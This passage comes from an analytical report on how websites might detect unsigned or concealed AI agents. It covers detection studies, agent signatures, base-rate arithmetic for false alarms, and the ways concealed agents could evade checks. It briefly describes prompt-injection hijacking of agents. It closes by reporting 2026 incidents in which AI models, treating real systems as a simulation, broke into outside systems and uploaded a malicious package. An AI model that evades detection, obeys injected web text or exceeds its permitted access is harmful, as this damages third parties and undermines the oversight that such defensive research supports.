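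Accuracy also fell on unfamiliar tasks. When Wang and colleagues trained their classifier on two of the tasks and tested it on the third, its F1 score using behaviour alone was between 0.63 and 0.80, depending on the task. Adding browser features raised the score to between 0.93 and 0.97. Some of the errors may come from mistaking one agent for another, which would not matter to a shop that only wants to separate agents from people.

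Unfamiliar agents are a bigger problem. Neither classifier had a category for them, so each would have to label a new agent as a known agent, a person or, in the second test, a crawler. Wang and colleagues think some of the differences between agents and people may also hold for new agents, but they did not test this by leaving an agent out of the training data.

Choudhary and colleagues came closer to such a test. They trained four detectors to separate people from simulated conventional bots, then tried them on 1,025 sessions in which Claude controlled a Chrome browser. Three detectors each classified 30% to 39% of those sessions as human. The fourth detected every session as automated, but it relied on incidental features, such as missing scroll events, that another agent might not share.

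The researchers then added a third category for agents and retrained their detectors, which caught every agent session. They attribute this to the extra category, but the new training data also included examples of the same agent doing the same kinds of task. The result is therefore weak evidence of how well the detectors would recognise a new agent.

### How many people would a detector flag?

The best classifiers in these three studies did not label any person as an agent, but the tests included few people. A detector that makes no errors on n people could still have a false alarm rate as high as about 3/n, because at that rate it would have about a 5% chance of making no errors in a test of that size.

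| Test | Human sessions in the test | People labelled as agents | False alarm rate still possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | About 109 | 0 | About 3% |
| Kang and colleagues | 30 | 0 | About 10% |
| Choudhary and colleagues | About 154 in each of ten runs | 0 | About 2%, from a single run |

Even these limits may be too low, because they hold only if the people tested resemble a website's real visitors. Each student in FP-Agent also contributed several sessions, so the classifier was probably trained on other sessions from the students it was tested on.

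Choudhary and colleagues' detectors misclassified 0.7% to 1.5% of human sessions as conventional bots. A shop that flagged all unsigned automation would wrongly flag those sessions too. The rate rose to as much as 3.4% when the researchers removed features that might reflect the visitor's task rather than the type of visitor. These figures depend on the simulated bots, some of which the researchers designed to resemble people.

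The human samples were also narrow. One consisted of undergraduates and another of people using a single laptop. The third came from a public collection of mouse movements by people solving CAPTCHAs, the puzzles websites use to screen out bots. Those people did not type, scroll or move between pages.

A shop's real customers vary much more than the people in these tests. Someone on a phone has no mouse pointer, a password manager fills in a form without pressing keys, and some people with disabilities navigate entirely by keyboard or voice. In each case the visitor shares a trait that helped identify agents in the laboratory. A detector could learn to allow for these groups, but it would need examples of them. A larger and more varied human sample might well produce false alarms that these tests did not.

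### Agents on the user's own device

A hosted agent accesses websites from a company's servers. A local agent runs on the user's device, often inside their browser, so much of the evidence a website collects describes the user rather than the agent.

*On the Internet, Nobody Knows You're an LLM Bot* (Fayolle, Laperdrix and colleagues, 2026) compared remote and local agents on a set of test websites. An address-checking service flagged 88% of the IP addresses ChatGPT Agent used as belonging to data centres or hosting companies, but none of those used by the local agents. Claude for Chrome and OpenClaw, both local, also had the same connection fingerprints as a person using Chrome on the same machines.

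The researchers protected the sites with common defences, including CAPTCHAs, computational puzzles and Cloudflare's free tools. OpenClaw and Claude for Chrome passed all of them when using Anthropic's Sonnet 4.5 model, while ChatGPT Agent got stuck at one of Cloudflare's checks. The local agents passed partly because they connected from a university network with a good reputation, and one Cloudflare tool even let through curl, a simple download program. However, a local agent connects through its user's network, so it can get the benefit of a good address from its user.

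A local agent can also shop under the user's own account. The store then sees a familiar customer and device, with cookies and a purchase history that it would normally treat as reasons for trust.

Behaviour can still expose such an agent. Five of the seven agents in FP-Agent ran locally, and the classifier recognised them about as well as the hosted ones. Fayolle and colleagues also report that they could tell all six of their agents from people by combining network, header and browser evidence, without using behaviour. They collected the human visits on two of their own machines, which also ran the local agents. This is a fair way to compare a person and an agent on the same computer, but two computers cannot represent the variety of people's devices.

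A user may choose a pair of shoes, let an agent fill in the delivery form, and then take over to pay. The laboratory studies compared sessions by people with sessions by agents, so their scores do not measure how well a detector would handle a session that mixes the two. The person's actions could hide the agent's, or the agent's actions could lead the shop to flag a customer who was present throughout.

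Research on detecting agents on company computers suggests that behaviour may not always distinguish an agent from an ordinary program. *Detecting Shadow AI* (2026) describes an AI agent and an ordinary program that ran the same script with the same pattern of network connections. They differed only in the remote service they contacted, so a detector could tell them apart only if it recognised the AI company's server. Software on the computer can check for that connection, but a website cannot, because it sees only the traffic that comes to it.

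Companies that sell detection are more optimistic. HUMAN Security claimed in February 2026 that agent traffic "is detectable today" with updated versions of well-known techniques. It said every agent it had analysed relied on at least one of three common tools for controlling browsers, but acknowledged that some agents take on the characteristics of consumers' devices. The article containing these claims includes no detection or false alarm rates, and it advertises the company's product for monitoring agents.

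Some signs that identify an unsigned agent could disappear when the company behind it updates its software. HUMAN Security recognises Genspark by a labelled element that the agent adds to every page, and Manus by a helper extension in its browser. Wang and colleagues found that the version of Browser Use they tested controlled Chrome through its own interface, so a detector that looked only for the three common tools might already miss it.

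Wang and colleagues also turned on Cloudflare's free controls for AI bots and sent all seven agents through their test site. Cloudflare fully blocked only Manus, which appears in its directory of verified bots and so had probably identified itself. It blocked some requests from the AI companies' own servers, but Claude and Comet completed their tasks from the user's device. Because these controls largely target known bots, the test shows what a small shop on the free plan could miss but is not a fair measure of Cloudflare's paid detection.

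### Cloudflare's test of Perplexity

Outside the laboratory, it is hard to know which unsigned visitors really are automated. Cloudflare found a way round this in August 2025, when it investigated complaints that the AI search company Perplexity was reading pages from which websites had blocked it. Corral, Singhal and colleagues, in *Perplexity is using stealth, undeclared crawlers to evade website no-crawl directives*, describe the test:

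1. They bought new domains that no search engine had indexed and that they had not made public.
2. They closed the sites to all bots in robots.txt, and blocked the two crawlers that Perplexity declares.
3. They asked Perplexity about the sites. It answered with details of what was on them.
4. They examined the visits and found requests that presented themselves as Chrome on a Mac, from addresses outside Perplexity's published list.

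Cloudflare then counted 3 to 6 million similar undeclared requests a day across its network, compared with 20 to 25 million from Perplexity's declared fetcher. It repeated the test with ChatGPT, whose fetcher read robots.txt and stopped. When Cloudflare removed that restriction and showed the fetcher a block page instead, it stopped again, and no undeclared requests followed. Cloudflare removed Perplexity from its list of verified bots.

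Perplexity's *Agents or Bots?* (2025) rejects the accusation. It argues that fetching a page to answer a user's question is different from crawling, and compares Perplexity's assistant to a human one. It also says Cloudflare confused Perplexity with other customers of Browserbase. Perplexity says it made fewer than 45,000 requests a day through Browserbase, which would be at most 1.5% of the traffic Cloudflare attributed to it. Dataconomy's *Cloudflare accuses Perplexity of evading anti bot rules* (2025) reports that a spokesperson had earlier said the bot was not Perplexity's and that Cloudflare's screenshots showed "no content was accessed".

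Perplexity's answers included content from the unpublished domains, which is strong evidence that something fetched the pages for Perplexity. Perplexity's distinction between fetching and crawling does not explain why an undeclared visitor appeared after the declared ones had been blocked. Daring Fireball (2025) cites the ChatGPT comparison in response to the suggestion that Cloudflare simply misunderstands AI assistants.

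The daily totals are less certain. Cloudflare says it identified the traffic with machine learning and network signals, but it did not publish enough detail for outsiders to check whether traffic from other Browserbase customers would have matched too. Both companies describe the disputed traffic as automated, but they disagree about whose it was. A detector can therefore correctly identify a visitor as a program but misidentify its operator. Identifying a program is enough to flag a visit for checking, but acting against an operator requires knowing who runs the program.

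Cloudflare also reported that its system scored all the undeclared activity it observed as automated, and that none of this activity passed its challenges. Any requests that Cloudflare failed to recognise would not be counted, so this is not a detection rate. The case also involved programs that fetch pages in bulk, which are probably easier to notice than a local agent making one purchase.

### From the laboratory to live traffic

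The laboratory results are good evidence that many current agents behave differently from people. They are much weaker evidence of the detection rate a shop should expect, and especially of the false-alarm rate.

Detectors can become outdated because agents change quickly. ChatGPT Agent's browser fingerprint changed while Wang and colleagues were still collecting data. Kang and colleagues did not test their classifier on later versions of the agents, and expect it to need continual updates. Neither study included Meta's Muse, which by October 2026 produced most of the agent requests that HUMAN Security counted, so even a perfect score in both studies would not show that a detector could recognise Muse.

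The laboratory agents were also mostly not trying to hide. Wang and colleagues conclude that the agents they tested do not actively evade detection by default, so their scores apply best to unsigned agents that aren't trying to hide. Choudhary and colleagues made their agent's mouse movements progressively more human, and their detector still recognised it every time. But the agent always worked through Playwright, a common tool for controlling browsers, and the detector relied on the way Playwright produces clicks and scrolls. The researchers say agents that work differently would probably require other detection methods.

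Large companies are best placed to improve on these results. *Proof-of-Agentness* notes that detecting agents reliably from passive observation generally requires large, varied and representative data, which favours providers that see traffic across many websites. A company such as Cloudflare could update its detector soon after a new agent appears, and could learn how people behave on phones, old computers and slow connections.

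Even a large provider usually doesn't know which visits actually came from agents, though. It can send its own agents through customers' websites to estimate how many it misses, but those agents may not resemble the ones that other people run. To measure false alarms, it needs visits that it knows came from people, and a successful login or a familiar device no longer proves that. Cloudflare could be fairly sure what was visiting its test domains because nobody else was supposed to know they existed, but a shop's website has to be public.

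## What does a missing signature tell an observer?

According to Meunier and Major, a website learns nothing about the sender from a missing signature. The request might come from a person or a program, and the program might or might not be hiding what it is. Researchers who have proposed identifiers for AI agents instead want websites to treat a missing identifier as a reason for caution.

### The draft's position

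In their IETF draft, Meunier and Major leave each website free to treat unsigned requests as it likes, but say the protocol gives it no grounds to treat them differently. They compare a missing signature to a key directory that fails to load, which is no evidence that the operator is dishonest. They added the passage on unsigned requests in one of the last revisions before the working group adopted the draft.

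This describes the web of 2026 well, because neither people's browsers nor most agents sign their requests.

The absence of a signal is evidence whenever some parties are more likely than others to send it. Meunier and Major's claim that absence "is not evidence about the party that did not send it" is therefore too strong as a general rule. If everyone who works in a shop wears a badge, it is reasonable to question a stranger behind the counter who has none, but a stranger in the aisles without one is almost certainly a customer.

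The passage makes more sense as a statement of the protocol's purpose. Signing is voluntary, and the draft says elsewhere that an agent that doesn't want to identify itself should not use Web Bot Auth. Signing would be less voluntary if websites could cite the standard as a reason to suspect agents that don't sign.

### The case for treating absence as a warning

*IDs for AI Systems* (Chan, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) proposes an identifier for each running instance of an AI system, such as one user's chat session, whereas a Web Bot Auth signature identifies only the service. The paper suggests that companies offering financial transactions to AI systems could rate-limit requests without an ID. Sites could require visitors that fail a CAPTCHA to show an ID or accept a restricted service. Software could also reject risky interactions, much as browsers warn people about websites without valid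 HTTPS certificates.

*Infrastructure for AI Agents* (Chan, Wei and colleagues, 2025) makes the same comparison for agents that lack certain safeguards. An earlier paper, *Visibility into AI Agents* (2024), suggests that a service might reject a request if the agent's identifier came without certain guarantees, such as guarantees about its security.

The three papers argue for limiting the harm that an agent without an identifier could do, because whoever deals with it can't look up its record or find someone to hold responsible. Restrictions also give operators a reason to adopt identifiers. None of the papers claims that an agent without an identifier is probably hiding something. The 2024 proposal for IDs is fairly mild, since it says that systems without them should still have access to services.

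A website can't treat a missing agent signature the way a browser treats a missing HTTPS certificate. Browsers can warn about every website without a certificate because any website can get one, but many of a website's visitors are people, who have no agent identifier to show.

Chan and colleagues recognise this difficulty in their 2025 paper. A service that deals only with agents could require IDs from all of them, but one that also deals with ordinary programs could not, because those programs have no IDs. They suggest CAPTCHA-like tests as a stopgap, which would work only if agents behave differently from people and other bots. They also mention that a service could watch a visitor more closely, or let it do less, if it used the site faster than people usually do.

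Some commercial filters already combine a missing signature with signs of automation. Edge Network's *"Block all bots" is now a business decision* describes a score for how human a visitor seems, with a cap for any visitor that shows clear signs of automation and declares no identity. Amazon's filter had a rule that blocked unverified AI bots, and AWS (2025) changed it to allow those with valid Web Bot Auth signatures. An unsigned visitor that looks like a person should pass both filters.

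*Signals in the Noise* (Bollinger, Aboserie and colleagues, 2026), a study of how outsiders might detect AI systems that have escaped human control, considers a different kind of absence, in which an account has no history and no matching identity on other platforms. It rates this as useful for screening but too prone to false positives to be a main method of detection. A person who values privacy may leave just as few traces, and an agent could build up a false history in advance.

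Meunier and Major's claim is about a missing signature alone, while most of these proposals concern a visitor that already looks like software. Bayes' rule, which shows how evidence should change a probability, applies to both cases.

### A worked example

Let h, a and c be the shares of sessions that come from humans, honest agents and concealed agents. Let s and v be the shares of honest agents' and concealed agents' sessions, respectively, that are signed. Humans never sign. The detector has a detection rate d and a false alarm rate f.

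An alert is an unsigned session that the detector calls agent-like. The chance that an alert comes from a concealed agent is:

**c·d·(1 − v) / [c·d·(1 − v) + a·d·(1 − s) + h·f]**

The numerator is the number of concealed agents that trigger an alert. The denominator is that number plus the honest agents that triggered an alert but didn't sign, and the people the detector mistook for software.

Suppose a group of shops receives a million sessions, of which 699,000 come from people, 300,000 from honest agents and 1,000 from concealed agents. No concealed agent signs. These inputs are illustrative, and the figure for concealed agents in particular is a guess.

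Without a detector, a missing signature is very weak evidence of concealment. If 10% of honest agents sign, 970,000 sessions are unsigned, and concealed agents account for 0.10% of them. If every honest agent signs, that share rises only to 0.14%, while the share of unsigned visitors who are people rises from 72% to 99.9%. So when honest agents sign, a missing signature on its own mostly suggests that the visitor is human. Meunier and Major are therefore nearly right in practice about a missing signature, at least as a sign of concealment.

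The table adds a detector that catches 90% of agents and wrongly flags 1% of people. The last row shows a better one, which wrongly flags only 0.1% of people.

| Honest agents that sign | False alarm rate | Alerts | Concealed agents | Unsigned honest agents | People | Chance that an alert is a concealed agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1% | 250,890 | 900 | 243,000 | 6,990 | 0.36% |
| 90% | 1% | 34,890 | 900 | 27,000 | 6,990 | 2.6% |
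| 99% | 1% | 10,590 | 900 | 2,700 | 6,990 | 8.5% |
| 100% | 1% | 7,890 | 900 | 0 | 6,990 | 11.4% |
| 100% | 0.1% | 1,599 | 900 | 0 | 699 | 56% |

A higher signing rate greatly reduces the number of visitors the shops would have to check for each concealed agent they found. At a signing rate of 10%, they would have to check 279. At 100%, they would have to check about nine, or fewer than two with the better detector. Checking every alert is worthwhile only if finding a concealed agent is worth more than the checks it takes. A shop might accept nine quick checks to stop a serious fraud, but would be unlikely to accept 279 to find an agent that was only comparing prices.

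### Why the false alarm rate sets the ceiling

The example starts with 300 honest agents for every concealed one. Among unsigned agents, the ratio of concealed to honest agents is higher by a factor of (1 − v)/(1 − s). With v at zero and s at 0.99, the factor is 100, which leaves three honest agents for each concealed one. The detection rate doesn't affect this ratio under the formula's assumption that the detector catches both kinds of agent equally often.

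Signing does not help separate concealed agents from people. There are 699 people for each concealed agent, and the detector is 90 times as likely to flag a concealed agent as it is to flag a person, so it flags about 7.8 people for each concealed agent it flags. That ratio doesn't depend on how many honest agents sign. Even if honest operators signed every request, the shops would still flag the same 6,990 people.

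The chance therefore can't exceed c·d/(c·d + h·f), which is 11.4% here. To raise that limit, the shops need a detector that makes fewer mistakes about people.

At low signing rates, a better detector hardly helps. If only 10% of honest agents sign, cutting the false alarm rate from 1% to 0.1% raises the chance only from 0.36% to 0.37%, because people account for less than 3% of the alerts. When about 97.4% of honest agents sign, people and unsigned honest agents trigger equal numbers of alerts. Above that point, reducing false alarms can raise the chance more than further signing can.

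Wider signing also changes the mix of visitors who are flagged. At a signing rate of 10%, 97% of them are agents, while at 100%, 89% are people. The number of people flagged stays the same, but their share rises because fewer agents are flagged. A shop that judged its detector by the share of flagged visitors that were agents would think it had become much worse.

The ceiling disappears where there are no human visitors. Chan and colleagues (2025) propose agent channels, which would separate agents' traffic from other traffic, for instance through a separate software interface. If all the agents in the example used such a channel, the shops could rule out people without a detector. At a signing rate of 99%, a quarter of the unsigned visitors would be concealed agents, and at 100% all of them would be.

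However, a concealed agent could avoid the agent channel and use the ordinary website. Chan and colleagues suggest stricter rate limits there, to encourage agents to use their own channel. This might work on an agent that makes thousands of requests, but it would hardly affect one that buys a single pair of shoes.

### How much the result depends on the inputs

The next table changes one input at a time. Every honest agent signs, and the false alarm rate is 1% unless otherwise noted.

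| Change | Chance that an alert is a concealed agent |
|---|---|
| None | 11.4% |
| The sessions include 10,000 concealed agents, and fewer people | 57% |
| The sessions include 100 concealed agents, and more people | 1.3% |
| The detector wrongly flags 3% of people | 4.1% |
| The detector catches only 30% of concealed agents | 4.1% |
| Half of the concealed agents sign | 6.0% |
| Scripted bots add 100,000 unsigned sessions, and 5% of them look like agents | 7.0% |

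The number of concealed agents matters most, and shops know less about it than about any other input. Increasing it tenfold has about the same effect as cutting false alarms tenfold.

The laboratory tests were small and most of their agents weren't trying to hide, so a false alarm rate of 3% and a detection rate of 30% for concealed agents are both plausible. The formula's single detection rate therefore probably overstates how well the detector finds concealed agents.

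If half of the concealed agents signed, the shops would catch only 450 of the 1,000, and fewer alerts would be correct. If concealed agents signed as often as honest ones, a missing signature would not help tell the two apart. If they signed more often, a missing signature would be slight evidence that an agent was honest.

Something similar to that last case happened with TRUSTe, a company that certified websites' privacy practices. Chan and colleagues cite research that found websites with its certificate were significantly less trustworthy than those without one. TRUSTe often hadn't made the checks it claimed to make, and the websites with the most to gain from looking respectable may have been the most eager to apply. A signature that is easy to get could attract untrustworthy operators in the same way.

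The formula leaves out scripted bots, which are common on the web and mostly don't sign. A shop may be glad to catch some of them anyway, but they make concealed AI agents harder to find, and they would remain among unsigned visitors even if more agents signed.

### The base-rate problem

Computer security researchers have long faced the same difficulty with intrusion detection, the search of a network's records for signs of a break-in. *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 2000) explains it with a medical test that is right for 99% of sick people and 99% of healthy people. One person in 10,000 has the disease. Among a million people, the test correctly identifies 99 of the 100 who are sick, but it also gives a positive result to 9,999 healthy people. Someone who tests positive therefore has only about a 1% chance of being ill.

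The base rate is how common the condition is before anyone takes the test, here one in 10,000. The fallacy is to ignore the base rate and assume that a test which is right 99% of the time is right about 99% of its positive results.

Axelsson then imagined a small office network that produces a million log records a day, including 20 affected by two break-ins. If a detector caught every break-in and raised a false alarm on one in 100,000 harmless records, 66% of its alarms would be real. If it raised a false alarm on one in 1,000, only 2% would be real. Lowering the detection rate from 100% to 70% matters much less, reducing the share of real alarms from 66% to 58% at the lower false alarm rate.

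People also stop responding to alarms that are usually wrong. Axelsson found no experiments on this in computer security, so he relied on studies of operators in power stations, paper mills and similar plants. These suggest that most operators lose faith in an alarm by the time half of its warnings are false. By that standard, the 11.4% in the worked example is poor, and even 56% is only just tolerable if a person has to respond to each alert.

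Unlike break-ins, agents are common. The detector in the example finds them easily because they account for 30% of sessions. The base-rate problem arises because the shops are looking for concealed agents, which account for only 0.1% of sessions. Signing helps by removing honest agents from the search, but the shops must still distinguish concealed agents from people.

Erbacher (2022), in *Base-Rate Fallacy Redux and a Deep Dive Review in Cybersecurity*, argues that false alarm rates had improved by at most a factor of ten since Axelsson wrote, while the volume of data had grown by much more. For one organisation that received about 120 million packets an hour in 2011, he assumed that a detector wrongly flagged 0.37% of packets, or about 443,000 an hour. If an analyst can examine 12 alarms an hour, the organisation would need nearly 37,000 analysts on every shift.

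The calculation is deliberately extreme, and Erbacher acknowledges that the problem is smaller when a detector judges whole sessions, as websites would, instead of packets. Even so, at 12 alerts an hour, reviewing the 7,890 alerts in the worked example would take about 660 hours, and reviewing the 250,890 alerts at a signing rate of 10% would take nearly 21,000 hours. Only an automatic first check would be practical at that scale.

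Erbacher also warns against judging detectors by accuracy, the share of all cases they get right. When every honest agent signs, the system in the example is right about concealment in 99.3% of sessions. A system that never flagged anyone would be right in 99.9%, missing only the 1,000 concealed agents. A vendor's claim of "99% accuracy" is therefore little help in deciding whether its alerts are worth checking.

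The problem has affected real detectors. *Living-off-the-Land Abuse Detection Using Natural Language Processing and Supervised Learning* (2022) describes an attempt to recognise malicious commands among the ordinary ones that computers run. The detector produced far more false positives than the researchers had expected, and they later traced this to the base rate. They recommend accepting the false positives and having analysts sort through them, because a stricter detector would miss more attacks.

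That advice suits a security team better than a shop. A security team that investigates a harmless command loses some of its own time, but a shop that challenges a legitimate customer also wastes the customer's time, and the customer may go elsewhere.

The false alarm rate also depends on who the visitors are. *Detecting Shadow AI* observes that software developers' computers constantly do things that might indicate an agent, such as opening encrypted connections, installing packages and running commands. A detector that rarely made mistakes in an accounts department could often flag developers wrongly. Two shops using the same detector could likewise have very different false alarm rates if their customers differ.

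### Adding evidence from the payment

The payment can provide further evidence when a session ends in a purchase. For simplicity, suppose that every session in the example does.

An agent token can clear an honest agent that didn't sign its web requests. If 90% of honest agents sign, 90% pay with agent tokens, and the two are unrelated, only 1% do neither. Dropping the alerts for agents that paid with tokens would then raise the chance that a remaining alert is a concealed agent from 2.6% to 8.5%, the same as if 99% of honest agents signed. The real gain would probably be smaller, because the card schemes expect agents to sign as well, so operators that skip one are likely to skip the other. If the same 10% skipped both, the chance would stay at 2.6%.

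A missing agent token, like a missing signature, is weak evidence of an agent, because people don't pay with agent tokens either. Knowing that both are missing can't raise the 11.4% ceiling.

A payment raises the probability that the buyer is an agent only if it carries some positive sign of software. An AP2 mandate is such a sign, but an agent meant to pass for a person would use a stored card instead.

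Behaviour at the checkout is harder to avoid but less reliable. A card network might notice, for example, that one card had paid at several unrelated shops within seconds. Suppose a test of this kind flags 80% of concealed agents and 5% of people, and every honest agent signs. The result depends on how the shops combine it with their existing detector:

| Rule | Concealed agents flagged | People flagged | Chance that an alert is a concealed agent |
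|---|---|---|---|
| Website detector alone | 900 | 6,990 | 11.4% |
| Both tests must flag the visitor, and their mistakes are unrelated | 720 | about 350 | 67% |
| Both must flag the visitor, but half of the people flagged by the first also fail the second | 720 | 3,495 | 17% |
| Either test is enough | 980 | about 41,600 | 2.3% |

Requiring both tests works well if they are wrong about different customers, but they could easily be wrong about the same ones. For example, someone whose browser fills in forms automatically may look like software on the page and also pay unusually fast. Letting either test raise an alert catches the largest number of concealed agents but adds tens of thousands of false alarms. Axelsson asked more generally how to make sure that combined security measures don't protect a system less well than the individual measures do. Bollinger and colleagues recommend weighing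 each signal by how reliable it is and how hard it is to manipulate, which is safer than counting signals.

Somebody also has to see both kinds of evidence, which the shop and the bank hold separately. *Visibility into AI Agents* notes that an agent's identifier in a financial transaction could be visible to the bank, the other party or both. If the shop sent its suspicion with the payment request, the bank could compare it with the card's history before approving the purchase. The bank would then also receive reports about thousands of innocent customers whose browsing looked automated.

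## Which agents would universal signing still miss?

Even if every honest agent signed its requests, a concealed agent could avoid the flag by signing too. In the worked example where every honest agent signs, concealed agents make up 11.4% of the alerts. If 500 of the 1,000 concealed agents also sign, that share falls to 6.0%, and the shops need about 17 checks to find one concealed agent, up from nine. If nine in ten sign, the share falls to 1.3% and the shops need 79 checks.

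As concealed agents leave the unsigned group, the flag weakens because the same 6,990 people still trigger it. Whether the shops can find the agents that left depends on whose signature those agents use.

### Signing under a new address

An operator with a bad reputation at one web address can publish a key at another and start again, as the Web Bot Auth draft acknowledges. The operator may not need to do this often, because Meunier and Major define no way for websites to share their assessments of an agent, so a site that blocks a signer doesn't warn others. A company that filters traffic for many sites could share these assessments, but only among its own customers.

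An agent that signs with a new address still reveals that it is software. Suppose the 500 concealed agents that sign all use addresses the shops have never seen, and so do 1% of the honest agents, or 3,000. If the shops checked every unfamiliar signer, one in seven would be a concealed agent. That rate is higher than among the flagged unsigned visitors, because the unfamiliar signers include no people.

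But the rate depends on the number of honest newcomers. If 10% of honest sessions came from unfamiliar addresses, as might happen when several new agents launched at once, concealed agents would make up only 1.6% of the group. Small honest operators would also face most of the checks, since few shops have seen them before. And addresses become familiar over time, so a patient operator would eventually drop out of the group.

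### Signing through a platform

Many developers run their agents on a hosted platform, which signs the requests for them. When Browserbase announced its work with Cloudflare, it wrote that Web Bot Auth would let it "assert the good intentions of our customer's agents". But a signature shows only that a request came through Browserbase. Any assurance about the agent's intentions depends on how carefully Browserbase vets and monitors its customers.

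A concealed agent is much harder to detect when it signs through a well-known service than when it signs from an unfamiliar address. The table assumes that every honest agent signs, 1% of them from unfamiliar addresses and the rest through well-known services. Half of the concealed agents also sign, and the last two rows show the results for each of these two routes.

| Group that the shops could check | Sessions | Concealed agents | Share |
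|---|---|---|---|
| Unsigned visitors that look like agents | 7,440 | 450 | 6.0% |
| Unfamiliar signers, if the other 500 use new addresses | 3,500 | 500 | 14% |
| Well-known signers, if the other 500 use platforms | 297,500 | 500 | 0.17% |

A shop would not check 595 sessions to find one concealed agent, but it could block the whole platform. Cloudflare points out that this could shut out honest users "who just want to order pizza".

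Cloudflare suggests anonymous credentials as a remedy. These are designed to let a user prove something to a website, such as being under a request limit, without revealing who they are. A shop could use them to slow down one customer that makes too many requests and keep serving the others. They would do little to expose a concealed customer that made a normal number of requests.

### Cloudflare's argument about the person behind the agent

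In *Agents aren't humans (but they kinda are)*, published by Cloudflare on 5 November 2026, Bryan Becker argues that websites see the agent but not the person it works for. The paper lists 14 problems that agents create for websites. Examples include disputed purchases and articles that nobody visits in person (Rijo, 2026, *Websites pay for nearly all 14 AI agent problems, Cloudflare argues*).

Becker's argument is mainly about hosted agents such as Meta's Muse and OpenAI's dots. He calls them intermediaries, like the proxies and virtual private networks (VPNs) that already stand between some people and the sites they visit. A website could once block proxies and VPNs and ask its users to switch them off. If most traffic came from agents, a site that blocked them would lose most of its visitors, so it would have to let the intermediary in and decide how far to trust it without knowing the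 user.

Becker proposes the Intermediation Principle, under which a website should be able to recognise, serve and hold accountable a user who sends an agent, just as if the user had come in person. The agent and its operator should also be accountable, because an agent can do things no person could, such as work around the clock on many tasks at once.

The paper also sets out a four-level scale of user identity. For finding a concealed customer, the important difference between levels on any such scale is whether the site can tell that two requests come from the same user. A stable label for each user, even without a name, would be enough for the site to notice that one of a platform's customers behaves differently from the rest and to block only that customer.

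Cloudflare announced a Trusted Agent Delegation coalition to develop standards for this, and the coalition will take the work to standards bodies including the IETF. Delegation here means that the agent can prove whom it works for as well as which service it belongs to. The position paper *AI Agents Need Authenticated Delegation* had already argued that anyone who deals with an agent must be able to verify who authorized it.

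It is too early to judge the coalition. Rijo reports that Cloudflare has not named the members, and a scheme like this would need the large agent companies because they hold the information about users. The IETF is also still working out what it wants. In *What Exactly Are We Identifying When We Identify an AI Agent?*, Flanagan (2026) describes identifying agents as a recurring theme of the IETF's 127th meeting in San Francisco, discussed in two working groups and a separate session on delegation and traceability. Flanagan asks why people want to identify agents and what that would mean for the people the agents act for.

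### What the Hashed User ID can and can't do

Cloudflare already offers its customers one way to act on a single user of a shared agent, the Hashed User ID. When somebody logs in to a website, Cloudflare hashes their username to create a label for that account. The same username always gives the same label on that site and a different one on other sites. According to Lee, in *Announcing Cloudflare Account Abuse Protection*, Cloudflare doesn't log or store the username itself as part of the service.

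Suppose one customer of a shopping agent keeps claiming a shop's free trial, and the shop works out which account is responsible. The shop can block that account's label without affecting the agent's other customers. The customer can open another account, but Lee argues that this is much harder than switching to a new IP address, especially if the site also screens out throwaway email addresses. Cloudflare's documentation, *Account Abuse Protection*, describes the feature as optional and in early access for enterprise customers.

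The Hashed User ID works well once a shop knows which account to block. It is much less useful for discovering that account.

Suppose a platform brings a shop 10,000 customers, all through an agent, and one of them is running a concealed agent. A detector that separates agents from people can't single out that customer, so the shop has to look for unusual behavior in each account. If its test catches the concealed customer and wrongly flags 1% of the honest ones, the shop is left with 101 accounts, 100 of them innocent. That narrows the search, but the base-rate problem has reappeared among the platform's customers.

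Even this test would miss several kinds of customer. A customer who never logs in has no label. One who does a little at each of 50 shops has 50 unrelated labels and may look harmless at every shop. The label also belongs to the account, so it stays the same whether a person or an agent logs in.

The platform is better placed than any shop to find a concealed customer among many honest ones, because it knows which of its customers sent each request and can follow that customer from site to site. Websites therefore depend mainly on the platform to look for such customers, and they can't be sure it will.

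### Hijacked agents

An agent with an honest operator can also do harm if someone else takes control of it, for example through a prompt injection on a web page. The agent's software still signs its requests, so the signature is valid, the key is in the right directory and the operator is correctly identified.

Computer security has an old name for this kind of problem, the confused deputy. The Decentralized Identity Foundation gives the example of Bob, who compiles code for Alice and saves the output in whichever file she names. Alice names the file that holds the billing records. Bob has permission to write to that file, so his output overwrites the records. Checking Bob's identity more carefully would not have prevented this, because he was who he claimed to be.

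The worked example counts a hijacked agent among the 300,000 honest agents because its operator isn't hiding anything, so at full signing the shops would never flag it. A shop that cares about harm more than concealment would therefore miss these harmful visits, and more signing would not reduce the number it misses. In *Intent, Not Identity*, Reyzelman (2026) makes the general point that a website can use an identity layer to learn who is visiting, but not to decide whether to let them in.

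Loosemore assumes that a hijacked agent will exceed its permission and advises services to set their own limits, such as a spending cap, a new confirmation from the customer before anything irreversible, and a way to undo actions. These limits apply equally to unsigned agents and to people, so a service can apply them without recognising the agent.

### Activity that needs no agent signature

Web Bot Auth covers only HTTP, and the card schemes cover only payments. An agent can also use other protocols to send email, log in to a remote computer or move files between servers, and none of these schemes requires a signature there. Even over HTTP, many services built for programs require only an account key or an access token.

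Darinor's *Your Agent Is Impersonating You* (2026) describes an agent that uses an employee's access token to work in the company's customer database. If a web page tricks the agent into exporting the customer list at two in the morning, the logs record it as a legitimate export by the employee.

A standard for fixing this has existed since January 2020. It uses a single token to name both the person who delegated the task and the program that carries it out. The log would then at least record that software had exported the list, although not that a stranger had told it to. According to Darinor, most companies that build agents have never heard of the standard.

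Undeclared agents stand out less in these settings. A shop expects most of its visitors to be people, so an unsigned program is unusual there. But programs are the normal users of services built for them, and nearly all of those programs are unsigned.

### A test case from 2026

Between 30 July and 9 September 2026, Anthropic disclosed four incidents in which its Claude models broke into real outside systems during cybersecurity tests. Their instructions described a simulation, but a misconfiguration had connected the models to the internet. One model, Claude Mythos 5, uploaded a malicious package to a public repository from which programmers download code for their own projects. CNN and The Indian Express reported that Meta and Google had confirmed similar incidents with their models.

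In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026), Anthropic concluded that the models had discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and had pursued their tasks recklessly. It found no attempt at concealment in the four cases. In this report's terms, the agents were probably undeclared but were not concealed, because their operator did not intend to hide them or intend them to be there.

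Requiring honest agents to sign their requests would probably not have marked this activity. Testers have little reason to set up signatures for traffic that should never reach a real website. A model in a cybersecurity test can also usually write and run its own programs, and their requests would be unsigned unless the network signed all outgoing requests. The mistake that opened a route to the internet might also have bypassed that step.

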